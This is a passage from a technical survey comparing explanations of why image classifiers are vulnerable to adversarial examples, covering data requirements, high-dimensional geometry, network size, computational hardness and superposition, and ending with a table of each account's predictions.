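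Other work questions how much this explanation accounts for. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that networks trained on robust features are still highly fragile under stronger attacks. Some adversarial examples also seem to use no predictive features. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. These blind spots could depend on which minimum training reached.

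Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. They also describe a dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with standard losses produces a fragile one. In that case, the selection reading and the feature account are descriptions of the same failure.

### The number of training examples

Robustness may also require more data than accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes of normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The centres have length $\sqrt d$ and the noise in each coordinate is of order $d^{1/4}$. A single training example is enough for a linear classifier with at most 1% error. But if the attacker can change each coordinate by $\epsilon$, any learning algorithm has a robust error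 close to one half when the number of examples is below a constant times

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

Extra examples can make a classifier more robust even when one example is enough for high accuracy. For example, let $d=10{,}000$, let each coordinate of $\theta$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the noise have standard deviation 5. A classifier that uses one labelled example as its weight vector is almost always right, because the noise in its weights mostly cancels out on a new point. An attacker can make that noise add up instead, so a change of about 0.25 per coordinate takes an average point to the boundary. The required change rises to 0.86 when the weights are averaged over 25 examples, and to 0.99 with 100 examples, close to the best possible value of 1.

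The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values before classifying removes the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images.

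Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that a shortage of data is the main cause. They prove that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, it can be identified from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the dimension. For Schmidt and colleagues' normally distributed classes, this number is of order $d$, but the search may take exponential time. More data also does not guarantee robustness under the ordinary objective, since in Allen-Zhu and Li's model gradient descent reaches a fragile network even with unlimited examples.

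### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

In high dimensions, even rare errors can be close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with points on two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

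$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The bound holds for any model, however it was trained.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Errors are farthest from the other points on average when they form a single cap around a pole. Even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator, so most points lie close to an error. In 500 dimensions, the average distance is about 0.10 for such a cap with an error rate of 1%. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below 2 in a million.

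Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from the 500-dimensional spheres. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also trained a network with quadratic units, whose score can be written as $\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^2-1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. This network is correct everywhere if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. Training on an unlimited supply of points brought all of them into this range. Training on a million points left more than 300 outside it, although the network again made no errors on 20 million random points.

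In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started this network at a solution with no errors. Further training lowered the average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The network moved away from a perfect classifier because the average loss does not directly measure whether every point is on the correct side of the decision boundary, not because it was stuck at a bad minimum.

The spheres are not hard to classify robustly. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a linear model on the length of the input would be enough, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. The theorem shows only that if a classifier makes errors, most points must be close to an error.

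Real images also allow more robustness than the spheres do. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry therefore does not require errors to be as close as they are in trained networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

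Dimension still seems to matter for images, even though *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that realistic images violate the assumptions of such impossibility theorems, because each class occupies a small region. On one of the paper's datasets, the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper does not establish whether high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks caused this drop.

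### Network size and smooth fitting

A network may be too small to fit its data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. If a network gives an example a score of 1 and the boundary is at 0, the robustness margin is at least $1/L$. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise level must have, up to logarithmic factors and a term that depends on the noise,

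$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them with a constant $L$ takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. On many high-dimensional distributions, such as points on a sphere, a smooth function has nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it fits all $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

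Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. A similar estimate for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robust networks of the time had. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

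The bound covers every function the model can represent, including all global minima, so better optimisation cannot avoid it, although stopping training before the network fits the noise can. A large network is still not automatically robust, as the ordinarily trained version of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows.

The assumptions about the data also matter, because without label noise a smooth function with few parameters might fit perfectly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded data distribution, but its bound for neural networks is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is weak once a network has more parameters than examples. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

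### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

There may be no efficient algorithm for finding a robust classifier, even when one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with this property for statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms use averages of functions over the data, each given with a small error, instead of individual examples. Many standard methods fit this description, including logistic regression and SGD.

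The construction starts from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions and hides two well-separated distributions, one for each class, in a randomly chosen subspace. Many of their averages match those of a normal distribution, so queries give very little information about where the subspace is. A linear separator is enough to learn the task non-robustly, but learning it robustly requires exponentially many queries in $d$, even for small perturbations. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), proved hardness under a standard cryptographic assumption for a task whose robust classifier tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples themselves.

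Computational hardness is a property of the task, and it limits every efficient algorithm of a given kind, whichever loss the algorithm minimises. A bad local minimum, by contrast, is a feature of a particular loss function, and training may avoid it with a wider network, new starting weights or another optimiser. The gradient of the average loss is a collection of averages over the data, so in the hidden-subspace task it contains almost no information about the direction that leads to a robust classifier. Gradient descent could therefore fail because the loss is nearly flat, even if it has no bad local minima.

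A convex problem can still be hard. The exact convex program for two-layer ReLU networks, for example, is usually too large to solve. Bad local minima also don't necessarily make a task hard. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, adding one or two hidden units was usually enough to avoid them.

Nobody has shown that image classification resembles these constructed tasks. People recognise images robustly, and adversarial training produces fairly robust CIFAR-10 networks with a manageable amount of computation. Hardness might still explain part of the remaining gap. It is the closest account in this section to the robust-training reading.

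### Features in superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit interference between a network's features. This interference comes from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition works if few features are active at once, but the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If a target feature has an overlap of $\epsilon_i$ with feature $i$, and the attacker changes feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, the target changes by $\sum_i\delta_i\epsilon_i$.

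With 100 evenly spread features in 20 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.2 in size. Activating one other feature with strength 1 therefore shifts a target feature by about 0.2. An attacker who spreads a change of the same total length over the other 99 features changes each by 0.1, but can shift the target by about 2.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The relation was not exact, since vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

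The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because researchers cannot yet control how much superposition these networks have. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, which suggests less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Adversarial training also changes much else in a network, so the comparison does not show that less superposition caused the robustness.

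*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also finds, mostly in simplified models, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and that the arrangement of features helps predict which attacks transfer. It does not claim that superposition is necessary, and small perturbations also fool logistic regression models, which have no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features.

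### Compressed features and the geometry of hidden layers

Gao and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because they base each decision on a small part of the available information. Their simplest case has $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. A linear network must output exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The weights for one class must therefore be perpendicular to all $d-1$ other points, which leaves a single direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a point has length 100, but its component along that direction is typically about 1. The perturbation needed to change the label stays roughly constant in size as $d$ grows, whereas a classifier that picks the nearest training point tolerates perturbations of up to about 70 in 10,000 dimensions.

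The $d$ conditions for each class determine its weights uniquely, so the fragile classifier is the only global minimum of a convex least-squares problem, and its fragility does not come from the landscape. But much of the effect comes from requiring exact zeros. If the weights for class $i$ were $x_i/d$, the correct score would be about 1 and the others close to 0, and the linear classifier would tolerate perturbations of about 70. Cross-entropy does not require exact zeros, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to ordinary classifiers. Gao and colleagues prove related results for non-linear networks and report that their predictions match experiments on trained networks.

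Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute fragility to how end-to-end training arranges hidden representations. They instead train one layer at a time. Each layer's loss combines cross-entropy with a term that keeps the ratio of distances between classes to distances within classes near a chosen value. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, the resulting networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than a network trained end to end. FGSM is a weak test because gradient masking can make the attack fail. The method also changes both the objective and the training procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of geometry.

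*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different geometric cause: the sets of inputs that a network assigns to the same concept have too many dimensions. It argues that removing adversarial examples might require reducing the number of dimensions.

### Predictions compared

The table compares these accounts with the four readings of the claim about non-convexity. "Global minimum" means a global minimum of the ordinary training loss unless an entry specifies a different loss. The last column shows whether each account is compatible with the training landscape also contributing to adversarial vulnerability.

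| Account | Convex models | Networks at a global minimum | Transfer between networks | Change of objective | Compatible with a landscape effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Fragile if they can use these features | Fragile | Common, because networks learn similar features | Helps if it penalises these features | Yes, training can affect which features a network learns |
| Too few examples | Fragile | Fragile, even for the robust training loss | Some perturbations work on all models | Limited benefit without more data | Yes, but the bound holds without one |
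| Concentric spheres | Fragile if errors remain | Fragile if errors remain | No clear prediction | Helps only by reducing errors | Yes, training affects the error rate |
| Network size | Fragile if too small and fitted to noise | Fragile if too small and fitted to noise | No clear prediction | Helps if it avoids fitting noise | Only in networks above the size limit |
| Computational hardness | Fragile if training is efficient | Robust for the robust loss with enough data, but hard to find | No clear prediction | Little help for efficient algorithms | Yes, it resembles the robust-training reading |
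| Superposition | Fragile if their fixed features overlap | Fragile if features overlap | Common if networks arrange features similarly | Helps if it reduces interference | Yes, training can affect the arrangement |
| Feature compression | Fragile when the fit must be exact | Fragile when the fit must be exact | Complete in the linear example | Helps if it permits an inexact fit | Yes, but the linear example has none |
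| Hidden-layer geometry | No clear prediction | Depends on the representation | No clear prediction | Helps if it separates classes in each layer | Yes |
| Trapping reading | Robust | Robust | Rare, unless networks reach similar bad minima | Helps only if it removes traps | Yes, by definition |
| Selection reading | Fragile if training favours a fragile fit | Robust or fragile, depending on the minimum | Common if training has a consistent bias | Helps if it favours robust fits | Yes, but convex problems can show the same bias |
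| Sharpness reading | Fragile at sharp minima | Fragile at sharp minima | No clear prediction | Helps if it flattens the minimum | Yes, by definition |
| Robust-training reading | Robust if the model can be robust and the objective includes attacks | Robust for the robust loss | No clear prediction | Limited by how well training solves the new problem | Yes, by definition |
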